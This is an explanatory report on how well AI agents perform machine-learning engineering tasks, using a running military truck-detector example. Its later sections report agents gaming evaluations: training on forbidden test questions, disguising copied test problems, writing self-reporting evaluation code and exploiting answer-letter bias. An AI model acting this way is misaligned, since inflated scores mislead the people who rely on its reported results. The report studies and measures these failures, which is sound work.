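Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their Kaggle tasks come with clear problem statements, clean and well-documented data, and clear measures of success. A working engineer has to settle several of these things alone, and Chan and colleagues say that working out the dataset and the measure is part of the problem in real research. They also had at least two engineers screen each competition, partly to make sure that the description left out nothing important.

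The test uses labels from the same source as the training data, so those labels count as correct even when they are wrong. If the analysts who label drone footage regularly mistake one type of truck for another, an agent that learns their mistake would score higher than one that learns to tell the trucks apart. A good engineer might look at a few hundred pictures, notice the problem and go back to the analysts. Agents can look at pictures too, but finding wrong labels would not raise their medal rate.

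The measure is also fixed, so an agent gets no credit for noticing a flaw in it, the way Meta's engineers noticed one in their search score.

Chan and colleagues accepted only competitions whose training and test examples came from the same distribution, so that they could make new test sets from the old training data. This rule is sensible for a benchmark, but it deliberately excludes distribution shift, which matters especially in war. An agent with a high medal rate can train a model to recognise striped trucks from plenty of labelled pictures. The medal rate does not measure whether the model would still work after the trucks were repainted, or whether the agent would notice if it didn't.

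## Training a model with no starting code or data

In the Kaggle tests, agents received ready-made data, but engineers often start a job with neither data nor code. Two benchmarks from 2026 put agents in roughly that position, one with language models and the other with models that also handle images, sound and video.

### A raw model and ten hours

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a raw language model and asked them to make it score as high as possible on one test. A raw model has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions, so it may respond to an arithmetic question with more arithmetic questions. Post-training fixes this, and AI companies employ teams of experts to do it.

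The agent gets the model, the target test, a program that runs the test, internet access and ten hours on one H100, a powerful data-centre graphics card. It gets no starting code, training data or suggested settings. It may use any method and almost any data, but it may not train on the test's questions, change the scoring program or submit a different model. Another language model checks each run for violations, and any run it flags receives the raw model's score.

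The benchmark uses four raw models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its seven tests cover school arithmetic, competition mathematics, graduate-level science, short programs, function calling, creative writing and health advice. Every agent trains a separate model for each of the 28 combinations of raw model and test.

Agents given no data had to find their own, and they mostly found it in public collections. This is fairly easy for arithmetic or programming, because people have published many exercises with answers. It is much harder when the model must recognize a truck that was repainted last week, because nobody has taken thousands of photographs of the truck with its new stripes. An agent could draw artificial stripes on old photographs instead.

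A military network may also be cut off from the internet. Shuzheng Gao and colleagues faced a mild version of this problem when they tested their own post-training agents, which had no web-search tool. They downloaded datasets for them that other agents had found useful. Someone in the military would have to do the same and guess in advance what the agent might need.

### One run, from 0 to 37%

Rank and colleagues published a condensed record of one run. Claude Opus 4.5, working in Claude Code, had to train Gemma-3-4B, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, to write short Python functions. Claude made a to-do list, checked the clock and the graphics card, and tried the raw model on 20 of the test's problems, none of which it solved.

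The agent then searched the web for a dataset of programming exercises and wrote a training program. The program used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training only a small set of added parameters. The agent also wrote a filter that checked the exercises for more than 70 function names from the test and removed any exercise that contained one, so that the model would not learn the answers.

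The first training run was far too big. The agent had set the program to go through about 203,000 examples twice. The program hit a time limit and stopped after 5 hours and 43 minutes, when it was 38% done and had an estimated nine hours left. An engineer would probably have noticed in the first few minutes that a job needing almost 15 hours would not fit into ten hours.

With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, trained on them once and doubled the number processed at a time. This run finished, but the software for running the trained model couldn't load it because a configuration file was missing. The agent worked out that Gemma 3, which also accepts images, needs a file describing how to prepare them even when the job involves only text, and it downloaded that file from the original model. The trained model now solved 28.7% of 150 problems. The agent then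 trained again, going through 30,000 examples twice, and reached 37.3% with less than an hour left.

The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes. The language model cost $4.62, and renting the graphics card would have cost less than $30 at the prices Rank and colleagues give.

The agent repaired a missing file and shrank an oversized job without help, both routine engineering tasks. The jump from 0% to 37% is less impressive than it looks, because raw models often fail these tests by putting the answer in the wrong form rather than by lacking the knowledge. Without any training, the four raw models averaged 12.8% on this coding test, and 31.5% when the researchers first showed them a few solved examples. So the agent may have spent much of its ten hours teaching Gemma how to format its answers.

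### Scores in March and November 2026

To combine the seven tests into one score, Rank and colleagues give each test a weight proportional to

1 / (score of the makers' version − score of the raw model),

where the makers' version is the one that the company behind the model post-trained and released. The difference is 83.5 points for function calling but only 27.7 for graduate-level science, so a point gained in science counts about three times as much.

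In March 2026 the raw models scored 7.5 on this scale and the makers' versions scored 51.1. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 23.2, a little over a third of the way from the raw models' score to that of the makers' versions. Progress had been fast: Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the previous September, had scored 9.9. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30 fairly easily, because teaching a model to follow instructions and format its answers would be enough. They thought going much further would probably require harder methods, such as training the small model on a stronger model's answers.

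Agents have since scored above 30. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a study of a new scaffold for this task, lists a score of 36.2 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same seven tests and four raw models. The study's own scaffold scored 39.0.

The newest agents' scores come from a later version of the benchmark, which drops function calling. Zheng and colleagues report them for a single raw model, Qwen3-4B, so they can be compared with each other and with the score of the version that Qwen's makers released, but not with the 23.2 from March.

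| Test | Raw Qwen3-4B | Trained by GPT-6 Astra | Trained by Claude Fable 5.1 | Makers' version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 3 | 21 | 25 | 53 |
| Graduate-level science | 13 | 38 | 37 | 45 |
| Health advice | 13 | 43 | 54 | 53 |
| Short programs | 37 | 84 | 81 | 77 |
| School arithmetic | 42 | 92 | 91 | 94 |
| Creative writing | 3 | 89 | 94 | 87 |
| Weighted score | 15.5 | 50.8 | 53.7 | 61.2 |

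Fable 5.1 closed more than four fifths of the gap between the raw model and the makers' version, and it beat the makers on three of the six tests. Competition mathematics accounts for about 6.9 of the 7.5 points that still separate the two overall, because Fable 5.1 is 28 points behind on that test, which carries 24.5% of the weight.

The scaffold still affects scores a lot. In the same comparison, Claude Opus 5 scored 39.9 in Claude Code and 50.2 in another scaffold, Locus. That difference is larger than the one between Fable 5.1 and the makers' version, so a strong language model's low score may be due more to the software around it than to the model.

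### Why agents beat the makers at function calling

Function calling is the skill a language model needs to operate other software. For example, given the request "What will the weather be in Kyiv tomorrow?" and a description of a weather program, the model has to write a command that calls the program with the right city and date. The raw models got 1.5% of such tasks right on average.

An agent running GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89%, while Google's own version scored 67%. Agents trained Hugging Face's small model, SmolLM3-3B, to 91%, compared with 84% for the company's own version. Codex Max sometimes trained on this test's answers, but runs in which the checker caught this counted as no improvement. Later agents do just as well. In the *TrainExplorer* comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% across the four models, compared with 85% for the makers' versions.

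The agents won partly because they had an easier job. Google wanted one model that could chat, reason, write code and behave safely in many languages, and its choices had to serve all of these goals. The agent could ignore everything except function calling. Function calling also suits an agent because a command is either right or wrong, and the scoring program shows at once whether a change has helped. Developers' post-training can take thousands of hours on graphics cards, so beating them at function calling in ten hours is still an achievement, but it does not mean the agent could have built Google's model.

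Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the benchmark, says the final score reflects "broad post-training competence". That phrase fairly describes the agents, but not the models they produce, each of which is trained for one test.

One study, *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), did have agents train a single model to do well on six tests at once. The tests covered mathematics, coding and tool use, and science and health. With the smaller of two Qwen models, the study's method averaged 41.1%, compared with 15.4% for the best existing method. With the larger one, and a different language model acting as the agent, the averages were 53.8% for the study's method and 40.8% for the best existing one.

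Their method resembles the combination of agent and tuner that *Agentic Search Spaces* proposed for tables of numbers. A language model first lists options for which datasets to use, how to process them, in what proportions to mix them and how to train. After each full training run, the language model proposes several new combinations of these options. A statistical model then estimates how well each would do in every subject and picks one to run. Agents can therefore be much better at training models for a broad range of subjects than the earlier results suggested, provided that something tracks which choices helped which subject.

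A truck detector is more like a function-calling model than a general assistant, because its task is narrow and each answer is right or wrong. It still needs a little breadth, since it might become worse at recognising plain trucks if a force trained it only on striped ones.

### Agents stick to their first idea and stop early

The agents that Rank and colleagues tested could use any method, but all relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model being trained example questions with good answers. Only Claude models also used reinforcement learning, in which the model being trained attempts the questions itself and training strengthens whatever produced correct answers. They always used it after fine-tuning, Sonnet 4.6 in a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. The agents spent most of their effort writing new versions of the same training program, with changes to the data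 or the settings. Opus 4.6 typically wrote three to eight versions, sometimes more.

A separate benchmark, *Agent² RL-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026), tests whether agents can build and run a whole reinforcement-learning pipeline themselves, including cases in which the model learns by interacting with a live environment. The benchmark is less relevant to a detector, which normally learns from labelled pictures.

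*TrainExplorer* measures how often an agent changes either its training objective or its source of data from one training run to the next. Claude Code did so 9.5% of the time. The study's own scaffold, using the same language model, did so 37.5% of the time and scored 39.0 to Claude Code's 31.7.

The scaffold differs in two ways. Before any training, an agent searches a library of more than 300 research papers and lists methods that might suit the task. The scaffold then changes only one component per run, so that any change in the score can be traced to that component. With the smallest model, leaving out the library search lowered the score by 5.3 points, and allowing several changes at once lowered it by 3.6. In one comparison on competition mathematics, Claude Code stopped improving after five hours, while TrainExplorer rose from 13% at five hours to 33% at ten.

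This is fairly strong evidence that sticking to one idea lowers agents' scores on hard tasks. The effect is probably smaller on a routine retraining job, where fine-tuning on new pictures is the obvious method and usually a good one. It would matter if that method failed, for instance because the stripes hid a truck so well in daylight that the force needed thermal images. *TrainExplorer* also says that its library may offer little guidance in specialised fields with few published papers, and much of the work on recognising military vehicles is unlikely to be public.

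Agents also tend to stop early. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically finished within two or three of their ten hours. Rank and colleagues tried a 20-hour limit but dropped it because agents often stopped before reaching ten. Within any one scaffold, longer runs tended to score higher, but not every agent would necessarily have gained by continuing. Opus 4.5 gained almost nothing after five hours, although GPT-5.1 Codex Max was still improving at ten. The worst cases were runs by Qwen3 Max, many of which ended within three hours without producing a usable model.

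Stopping early is probably the easiest of these faults to fix. When Zheng and colleagues collected training records from agents, they used a separate program to restart any agent that quit before its time ran out. Other mistakes are harder to see from outside. Shuzheng Gao and colleagues found agents training repeatedly on very small datasets without correcting the setting that marks where an answer ends. The resulting model did not stop writing where its answer should have ended.

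Developers can reduce such mistakes by training the agents, as both of these studies did. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a small model and measured its performance as a post-training agent on the original benchmark's seven tests. Its score rose from 13.1 to 30.0, slightly above the 27.8 they measured for GPT-5.5. Zheng and colleagues raised the score of a larger model, GLM-5.3, from 36.6 to 48.2 on the later version of the benchmark. Their training data overlapped with the coding test, but the model also improved on all the other tests.

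### Images, sound and video

Detectors work on images, so results on language models may not carry over to them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MMPostTrainBench*, gave six agents Qwen3-Omni, a 30-billion-parameter model that takes in text, images, sound and video. In each run, an agent had eight graphics cards and 24 hours to improve the model at one of eight tasks, such as answering academic questions about an image, reasoning about a recording or repairing software using pictures. The agent could try candidate models on development questions but not on the hidden test. Each agent attempted each task three times.

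The results were poor, with 25 of the 48 average scores (six agents on eight tasks) below that of the untouched model. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, raised the mean score from 43.7% to 44.4%, and the worst, Claude Opus 4.8, lowered it to 40.6%. Agents improved the model in seven of 12 cases on audio tasks but only three of 12 on video tasks. GPT-5.6 Terra used nearly all of its 24 hours and still finished slightly below the starting score.

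Agents did better on the language benchmark than on the vision one, but this may have more to do with how much training the models had already received than with the difference between language and vision. PostTrainBench starts from a raw model, and an agent can gain a lot by teaching it to answer in the right form. Qwen3-Omni's makers had already post-trained it, so those gains were gone before the agents began. A detector that misses striped trucks falls between the two. Its makers have trained it well, but it has one specific gap that new pictures could fill, so an agent should find it easier to improve than Qwen3-Omni.

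Training for one task often damaged another. Qwen 3.8 Omni Flash did best of the agents on the image task, but the model it trained for it lost almost ten percentage points on a test of reasoning about sound. When Gemini 3.8 Flash trained the model on combined sound and video, the model's scores on the image and audio tests fell by an average of 15 points. Yuxin Liu and colleagues gave the agents only one ability to improve in each task and did not tell them to protect the others. A military force could name several abilities, and could reject any new detector that did worse on plain trucks or civilian vehicles.

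Agents also sometimes submitted a weaker model than the best one they had produced. In one run on the image task, Opus 5 produced a candidate that would have scored 48.6% on the hidden test, but submitted one that scored 43.3%. Part of that difference comes from picking the best candidate after seeing the test scores, since the top scorer on any test is also likely to be one of the luckiest. But the agents also had trouble telling their candidates apart. In one run, Qwen 3.8 Omni Flash had three candidates that answered 62, 62 and 59 of 137 development questions correctly. With so few questions, chance can easily move a score by four percentage points, and the three candidates' scores on the hidden test were less than two points apart.

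A force would have the same difficulty with a new paint scheme. If it had 200 photographs of striped trucks and kept 100 for testing, it could detect a large improvement but could not reliably tell which of two good detectors was better. A better agent would not help much, because the force would need more photographs.

The researchers then built a scaffold called MMResearch, which records past attempts and keeps the best model so far, starting with the untouched one. It replaces that model only if a candidate scores higher on development questions. With MMResearch, neither of the two agents tested ended below the starting score on any of four tasks. Opus 4.8 scored up to 7.75 points higher than it did without the scaffold. On three of the four tasks, however, its final score was identical to the untouched model's, which suggests that it had returned that model. Returning the original is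 much better than submitting a worse model, and a force would want the same protection, but it doesn't improve the model.

On the image task, MMResearch improved on the untouched model by about two points with both agents. Agents can therefore improve a well-trained model that works on images, but the gains are small by 2026 standards, and agents need a careful scaffold to keep them.

### Choosing the next experiment

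*RE-Bench* (2024), an early comparison of AI agents with people by METR, gave agents and 61 human experts the same seven open-ended research tasks, such as making a piece of graphics-card code run faster. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with a total of 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high. The agents of 2024 worked very quickly but improved much less with extra time than the experts did.

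A better scaffold can correct part of that weakness. TrainExplorer and Claude Code ran on the same language model, but TrainExplorer changed its approach about four times as often and kept finding improvements late in its ten hours. No human experts took part in that comparison, so it doesn't show whether agents now choose experiments as well as people do.

Efficient choices may not matter much for retraining a detector, because they save the most when experiments take a long time. If a detector takes an hour to retrain, a bad choice wastes an hour, which is little compared with the days a force may spend collecting photographs.

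## Changing and repairing a machine-learning system already in use

Much of MLOps consists of changing systems that are already in use. An agent doing this can't organise the code and data however it likes, as it could when training a model from scratch, because other programs already depend on the system. For example, if a truck detector that reports "truck" or "no truck" is replaced by one that reports the type of truck, the map display that reads these reports may stop working, even though the new detector is better. The images also arrive in a fixed format, the drone's software prepares them in a particular way, and alarms go off when certain numbers leave their usual range. The agent has to make its change fit all of these or update them to match.

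### A good model with the wrong inputs

Train/serve skew, the mismatch between training code and field software, shows why this work is hard. Suppose the detector uses each vehicle's length to help tell trucks from cars. Engineers call a calculated input like this a feature. The software estimates it from the number of pixels the vehicle covers and the height of the drone:

length = pixels × height / focal length

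In this example, the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels. From 100 metres above the ground, an 8-metre truck covers 80 pixels, and the formula gives 80 × 100 / 1,000 = 8 metres. The training code correctly uses height above the ground, but the drone's software takes the height from the navigation system, which measures it from sea level. If the ground is 150 metres above sea level, the drone calculates the same truck's length as 80 × 250 / 1,000 = 20 metres. The detector was never trained on a 20-metre truck of this kind and may well reject it.

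Nothing crashes, and the detector does well on its held-out test set because the training code calculated those lengths too. Retraining wouldn't help, since the new model would learn from correct lengths and then receive wrong ones in the field, just as the old one did. Somebody has to notice that the training code and the field code, which may be written in different programming languages and maintained by different teams, handle height differently. An agent told only to raise the test score has no reason to look at the field code.

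### 212 changes to existing systems

The Oracle researchers' benchmark, MLOps-Bench, consists of work like this. Tran and colleagues built 212 tasks from 31 public repositories (folders of code, settings and tests that make up software projects). The tasks fall into seven categories of about 30 each. Five are data pipelines, feature engineering, model training, model serving and monitoring. The sixth covers the automatic checks that determine whether a new version may be released, and the seventh, called "end-to-end", covers changes that span at least two of the other stages.

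In one end-to-end task, the agent is given a repository for forecasting waiting times for hospital treatment and has to add a system that blocks unsafe releases. The data must have at least 10,000 rows and fewer than 0.5% duplicates. The new model may be at most 2% worse than the old one, and 95% of its answers must arrive within half a second. The finished code has to approve each release, block it or allow a limited trial.

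Tran and colleagues used Claude to help write the tasks. For each one, their software generated a request, a correct solution and a flawed solution of the kind a hurried engineer might write, such as a release check that never fails. It then generated tests, about three per task to check the new behaviour and about four to check that existing behaviour still works. The researchers kept a task only if the correct solution passed every test and the flawed one failed for the intended reason. They used 25 tasks to develop the method and scored agents on the other 187. An agent solves a task only by passing all its tests.

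| Agent | Language model | Tasks solved | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) | GPT-5.5 | 31.2% | 68.7% |
| Claude Code | Opus 4.6 | 19.4% | 52.9% |
| Basic agent | GPT-5.5 | 16.9% | 47.9% |
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5% | 52.3% |
| Basic agent | Sonnet 4.6 | 14.5% | 39.2% |
| Basic agent | GPT-5.2 | 13.4% | 31.4% |

The scaffold matters here, as it did in the Kaggle tests. GPT-5.5 solved nearly twice as many tasks in Codex as in the basic agent. Codex can explore the repository, run its tests and repair mistakes.

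Codex's two figures also imply that its failures cluster in certain tasks. A task has about seven tests. If Codex had an independent 68.7% chance of passing each one, it would pass all seven in only 0.687⁷, or about 7%, of tasks. It solved 31%, and on the rest it passed roughly 55% of the tests, so many tasks were entirely right and others were wrong in several ways at once. Where somebody has written tests, this clustering makes an agent's work somewhat easier to check, because a change that fails three tests is easier to catch than one that fails a single obscure test.

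The percentages of tests passed make the agents look better than they were, because 736 of the 1,299 tests in the scored tasks check existing behaviour. An agent that changed nothing should pass about 57%. Only Codex scored above that level. The two Claude Code agents scored slightly below it, by a margin that could be due to chance, but the three basic agents scored far below it, evidently because they broke working code. One bad import (a line that loads another file or library) can stop a program from starting and so fail every test that needs the program. Bad imports probably also explain some of the clustering.

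The coding agents did best on monitoring and end-to-end tasks. The end-to-end result is surprising because those tasks should be the hardest, but some of them may mostly involve adding new files rather than changing old ones. Several agents still had difficulty with feature engineering and serving, the two stages where the truck-length mistake would occur.

In 57% of the tasks that Codex failed, the main fault was code that did the wrong thing. Bad imports accounted for 21% and missing libraries for 14%. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 had more trouble fitting its code into the repository, with 35% of its failures due to bad imports and 20% to missing libraries. An engineer would discover a bad import the first time the program ran, but code that runs and does the wrong thing could stay in use for months.

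Low scores can also come from bad tests, so Tran and colleagues had engineers compare the tests for ten tasks with the original requests. The tests for nine tasks covered the request, and those for the tenth covered about 85% of it. Ten is a small sample, but the result suggests that the agents, rather than the tests, caused most of the failures.

The kind of tasks tested and the age of the models are better reasons to doubt that 31% describes what agents can do for a military force today. The tasks are synthetic, and most of the repositories are for predicting things like loan approvals, house prices or which customers will leave, so few resemble a truck detector. The models were also out of date when the paper appeared in October 2026, and earlier results on data pipelines show how much a newer model can change such a figure.

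### Data pipelines

*ELT-Bench* (2025) tests agents on building 100 data pipelines. Each pipeline has to extract data from sources such as databases and files, load it into a central store, and transform it into usable tables. In the original tests, an agent running Claude Sonnet 3.5 successfully extracted and loaded the data in 37% of tasks but produced only 1% of the final tables correctly.

Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026), in *ELT-Bench-Verified*, repeated the test with the same scaffold and a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Success at extraction and loading rose to 96%, and the share of correct tables to 23%. To investigate the remaining failures, they used a language model to identify the calculation that would reproduce the expected answer for each of 660 columns the benchmark had marked wrong, and a data engineer reviewed the model's reasoning. Of the 81 failed tasks they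 examined, 83% contained at least one fault in the benchmark, such as a scoring program that rejected a percentage because of its format.

The benchmark was at fault in only a third of the 660 columns, so most of the agent's mistakes were real. After the researchers corrected the scoring and dropped 30 columns with unreliable answers, the share of correct tables reached 33%. One new model and the repaired benchmark had together raised that share from 1%, and MLOps-Bench's 31% may prove as temporary as that 1% did.

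Upkeep is more like changing an existing pipeline than building a new one. *DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2025) includes 50 tasks in which a model must change an existing pipeline, typically by editing about a dozen files. GPT-5, the best model tested, fully solved 20% of them within eight attempts.

Lei and colleagues' results on new pipelines help explain why the work is so hard. They first scored each part of a pipeline separately, supplying it with correct inputs, and GPT-5 averaged 62 out of 100. When they let errors pass down the pipeline and gave a part no credit if anything it depended on was wrong, the average fell to 31. Similarly, if the first program in a detector's pipeline cropped every image badly, the detector would learn from pictures showing only part of a truck, even if the training code were perfect.

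More recent agents do better. *DataClawEval* (Meng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 language models on 100 data-engineering tasks reconstructed from code in use at Tencent, a Chinese internet company. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 74.9 out of 100. The score gives partial credit for the output and usually reserves 30% for how carefully the agent worked, so it is not a success rate.

Meng and colleagues also ran four of the models three times on each task. Hy3 solved 76% of the tasks at least once but only 49% all three times. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the four, with a gap of about eight percentage points between the two figures. A force that retrains a detector every week needs the agent to succeed every week, so the share of tasks solved all three times is the better guide.

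Developers can raise an AI system's success rate without waiting for a new model. *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (Yoo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimiser from the data company Snowflake in which a coding agent repeatedly revises another AI system. The agent can look up what earlier versions got right or wrong, and it tries out each revision on the live system before submitting it. The share of data-engineering tasks solved rose from 59.1% to 77.4% on tasks the optimiser had not seen. The best rival optimiser reached 73.6%.

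All these benchmarks use tables, mostly from business databases. A pipeline for drone images would probably have fewer sources to combine, which should make it easier to build, but its errors may be harder for an agent to find. An agent can check a column of payments against a known total. If every bounding box in a set is 20 pixels too far to the left, the coordinates still look normal, so a person or a model that is good with images has to look at the pictures.

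### Improving other people's research code

A force that wants a better detector may start from published academic code, which is often untidy. *DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) tests agents on 48 repositories that accompany research papers. The agent receives the paper, code, data and published score, and has to beat that score. Nearly half of the tasks (23) involve images, including one on distinguishing car models and another on finding defects in industrial products.

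The code is imperfect, but Moukpe and colleagues excluded the repositories most in need of repair. They had workers spend 15 to 20 minutes trying to install each of about 380 candidate repositories, and discarded any with a missing module or with training that would not start, which kept the tasks possible.

They compared a plain scaffold adapted from METR's earlier work with their own ARG scaffold, which follows several possible solutions at once, backs out of those that fail and analyses what went wrong. Each agent had 24 hours in total, split into either four attempts of up to six hours or two of up to twelve.

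| | Plain, 6 hours | ARG, 6 hours | Plain, 12 hours | ARG, 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5: runs that beat the published score | 9.4% | 33.9% | 15.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4: runs that beat the published score | 24.5% | 30.2% | 22.9% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5: runs flagged for cheating | 10.9% | 0% | 9.4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4: runs flagged for cheating | 33.3% | 0% | 47.9% | 0% |

The ARG scaffold more than tripled GPT-5's success rate but made little difference to Claude Sonnet 4's, and in the longer runs Claude did slightly worse with it. A scaffold that helps one language model may not help another, so a force that replaces its model should retest the scaffold with the new model.

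Beating the published score by any amount counts as a success. The five best tasks accounted for between 58% and 98% of the total improvement, depending on the set-up. In six-hour runs with ARG, GPT-5 succeeded in 24% of its attempts on image tasks, compared with 58% on a group of tasks that mostly used tabular data.

With ARG, GPT-5's success rate per attempt rose from 34% to 49% when each run was extended to twelve hours. But the share of tasks it solved at least once fell from 62.5% to 56.2%, because it had only two attempts at each task. A force with one urgent detector to fix might do better with several short attempts, provided it has a test good enough to identify the best result.

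### Cheating in the same benchmark

The last two rows of the table concern reward hacking, which Moukpe and colleagues call specification gaming. An agent does this when it raises its measured score by means other than doing the intended task, for example by writing a program that always reports 95% accuracy without measuring anything.

The researchers checked for this in several ways. One program searched the agent's code for hard-coded scores. Another looked for a saved model and for training logs showing that the loss fell. Language models also read the code and the record of the whole run. When Claude Sonnet 4 used the plain scaffold and had twelve hours, these checks flagged 48% of its runs, more than twice the share that succeeded.

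The checks used by Moukpe and colleagues flagged none of the runs with ARG, of which there should have been 576 across both models. The researchers did not switch off parts of the scaffold to find out which one made the difference. They also did not measure how often the checks miss cheating or flag runs without any. Both language models date from 2025, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current agents.

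The benchmark's design made cheating easy. Its scoring program runs an evaluation function written by the agent, so the agent can get a false score by writing a function that misreports the results. The agent has the same opportunity during upkeep if it can edit the repository that holds the code for testing the model. A force can remove most of that opportunity by keeping its test pictures and scoring code where the agent can't change them.

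### Finding out why training went wrong

The best evidence on diagnosis comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model. OpenAI collected 41 real bugs from its own research experiments that had each taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41, a clear improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol, though OpenAI still considers the problem "not fully solved".

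The score is much higher than anything in MLOps-Bench, partly because the model is newer and partly because the job is different. An agent fixing a bug that researchers have already noticed has something definite to look for, while an agent adding a requested feature has to preserve everything the request doesn't mention. Six of OpenAI's tasks are closer to the harder situation, because the model has to rediscover misbehaving models or faulty training environments without a hint about what to look for.

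Many faults have obvious symptoms, such as a crash, after which the agent can read the error message and try a known remedy. Meta's agents have a runbook for such cases. Silent bugs produce no crash or error message. *TTrace* (2025) describes a training run in which the loss followed that of a correct run so closely that the bug became visible only after 4,000 steps, so an agent watching the loss curve would have missed it until then.

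Silent bugs also tend to be outside the model. *torchtest2* (2026), a paper on a tool that checks models before training, examined 28 reported problems with programs written in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Thirteen raised an error, six were questions rather than bugs, and nine were silent bugs. Six of the nine were in places the tool could not check. One program, for example, shuffled the inputs and the labels separately, which in a truck detector would pair each picture with the boxes from another picture. In a second collection of 18 silent errors, 15 were in places the tool could not check.

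Agents have an advantage here over a tool that examines only the model, because they can also read the data pipeline and the training loop. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's score partly to its being better at searching large codebases. No published test measures how often an agent would find a silent bug in a detector that everyone believed was working, the case that would worry a military user most.

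Failures are also harder to diagnose in very large training jobs. According to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), the same symptom can come from an engineer's code, the network or a faulty machine, and a job that hangs may write nothing to its log for 30 or 60 minutes. A force retraining a truck detector would avoid most of these problems, because such a detector normally trains on one or a few graphics cards.

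Agents sometimes cause the failure themselves. In a case from *InnovatorBench* (2025), an agent had roughly 21 hours left for a training run that needed about ten, but it stopped the run to look for a faster method and ended up with a worse model. Another agent started a job on one graphics card, lost track of it, and 55 steps later launched a second job that needed all the cards. Newer models may be less likely to stop a run early, and a scaffold that lists the jobs already running would prevent the second mistake.

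When drone crews report that a detector has begun to miss trucks, the first step is to find out whether its training is at fault. The cause may be new paint on the trucks or a recent update to the drone's software. An agent could run the images that the detector got wrong through both the training code and the drone's code, then compare the results. If the two give different lengths for the same truck, an engineer or an agent can correct the drone's code that day. If the results match, the force probably needs new training pictures. The comparison is simple, but it is possible only if the drone saved the images and somebody brought them back.

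## Whether the scores agents report can be trusted

Almost every result so far is a score, and a score is useful to a military force only if it predicts how the model will do on new pictures. A score can be too high because a flaw in the test lets the answers reach the agent, which is called leakage. It can also be too high because the agent broke a rule to raise it, for example by training on test questions it was instructed not to use, which is a form of reward hacking. An agent that follows every rule can still overestimate its model. If it trains many models and keeps the one that does best on its own check, that model probably did best partly by luck.

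These problems need different remedies. People have to fix a flawed test, and restricting an agent's access can stop it from cheating. Even then, a good score may be due to luck, which only testing on fresh data can reveal.

### Tests that give away their answers

In four of the 75 Kaggle competitions in MLE-bench, the files that agents receive reveal test answers. In one, agents must predict which online requests for a free pizza succeeded, and a data field for the giver's username reveals the answer. In the other three, stray files reveal the answers, which are hand gestures, a phone's position or the outlines of structures in kidney tissue. An agent that explores its data thoroughly, as a good engineer would, may well find these answers.

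The public leaderboard has a column for "known leakage", but Chan and colleagues tick it only when an entry's developers say that their agent used leaked answers, so an entry without a tick may have used them too. Chan and colleagues have postponed repairing the faulty tasks until a second version of the benchmark so that existing results stay valid, and new entries must still include those tasks.

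The leaks could have raised a score by at most 5.3 percentage points, because they affected four of the 75 competitions. Disarray, which used leaked answers, was about 16 points ahead of the best unticked entries, so the leaks explain no more than a third of its lead. The other ticked entry, LoongFlow, was only 1.3 points ahead, and a single competition would account for that.

Another fault on the benchmark's list, harder to spot, is that some speakers in a speech-recognition competition appear in both the training and test data, so a model may do better on the test than it would with new speakers.

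Some tests are easy to guess. In MMPostTrainBench, the benchmark for models that handle images, sound and video, Liu and colleagues found that D was the right answer to 91.6% of the questions in one test, so always answering D would earn that score. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Omni Flash each trained a model that chose D about two thirds of the time or more. These models scored 71.3% and 68.4%, compared with 59.9% for the model before this training, but both scored below 50% when each answer letter counted equally. A truck detector could likewise score well by always reporting a truck if nearly all the test pictures contained one. Counting its false alarms on many pictures without trucks would expose this.

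Liu and colleagues flagged both runs and replaced their scores with the untouched model's, but they audited only one of the three runs for each agent and task. Gemini and Qwen still have average gains of 5.0 and 4.0 points on this test, the largest in the study. Those gains come entirely from unaudited runs and may well reflect the same shortcut.

### Agents that break the rules

The agents that post-trained language models in PostTrainBench generally knew not to train on the target test, and often repeated this rule in their notes. But Rank and colleagues found 23 violations across five agents in an automated audit of a newer batch of runs. Claude Opus 4.6, the best-scoring agent, committed 12 of them in 84 runs, including eight on the test of short programs.

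Test data got into training in four ways:

- Most often, an agent loaded the test and trained on it. MiniMax M2.5 took all 448 graduate-level science questions and repeated them ten times, with a comment in the code stating that the purpose was to overfit.
- Some agents copied test questions into their own scripts as "synthetic" examples. Opus 4.6 once added a suffix to the function names and left the rest of each problem unchanged, which Rank and colleagues interpret as an attempt to hide the copying.
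- Opus 4.6 also looked up which function-calling questions its model had got wrong and wrote training examples aimed at those failures. Kimi K2.5 did something similar with the marking criteria for the health test.
- Opus 4.6 used a public dataset that contained problems derived from the test.

These cases differ in seriousness, though an inflated score is just as misleading when the inflation is accidental. Studying a model's failures and collecting data to fix them is ordinary engineering when the failures come from validation data. Here the agents had no official validation set, and the scoring program they were free to use ran the target test. Using a contaminated public dataset may be an honest mistake. Some of GPT-5.1 Codex Max's violations may be too, since it trained on function-calling questions from a file labelled "train" that actually contained the test.

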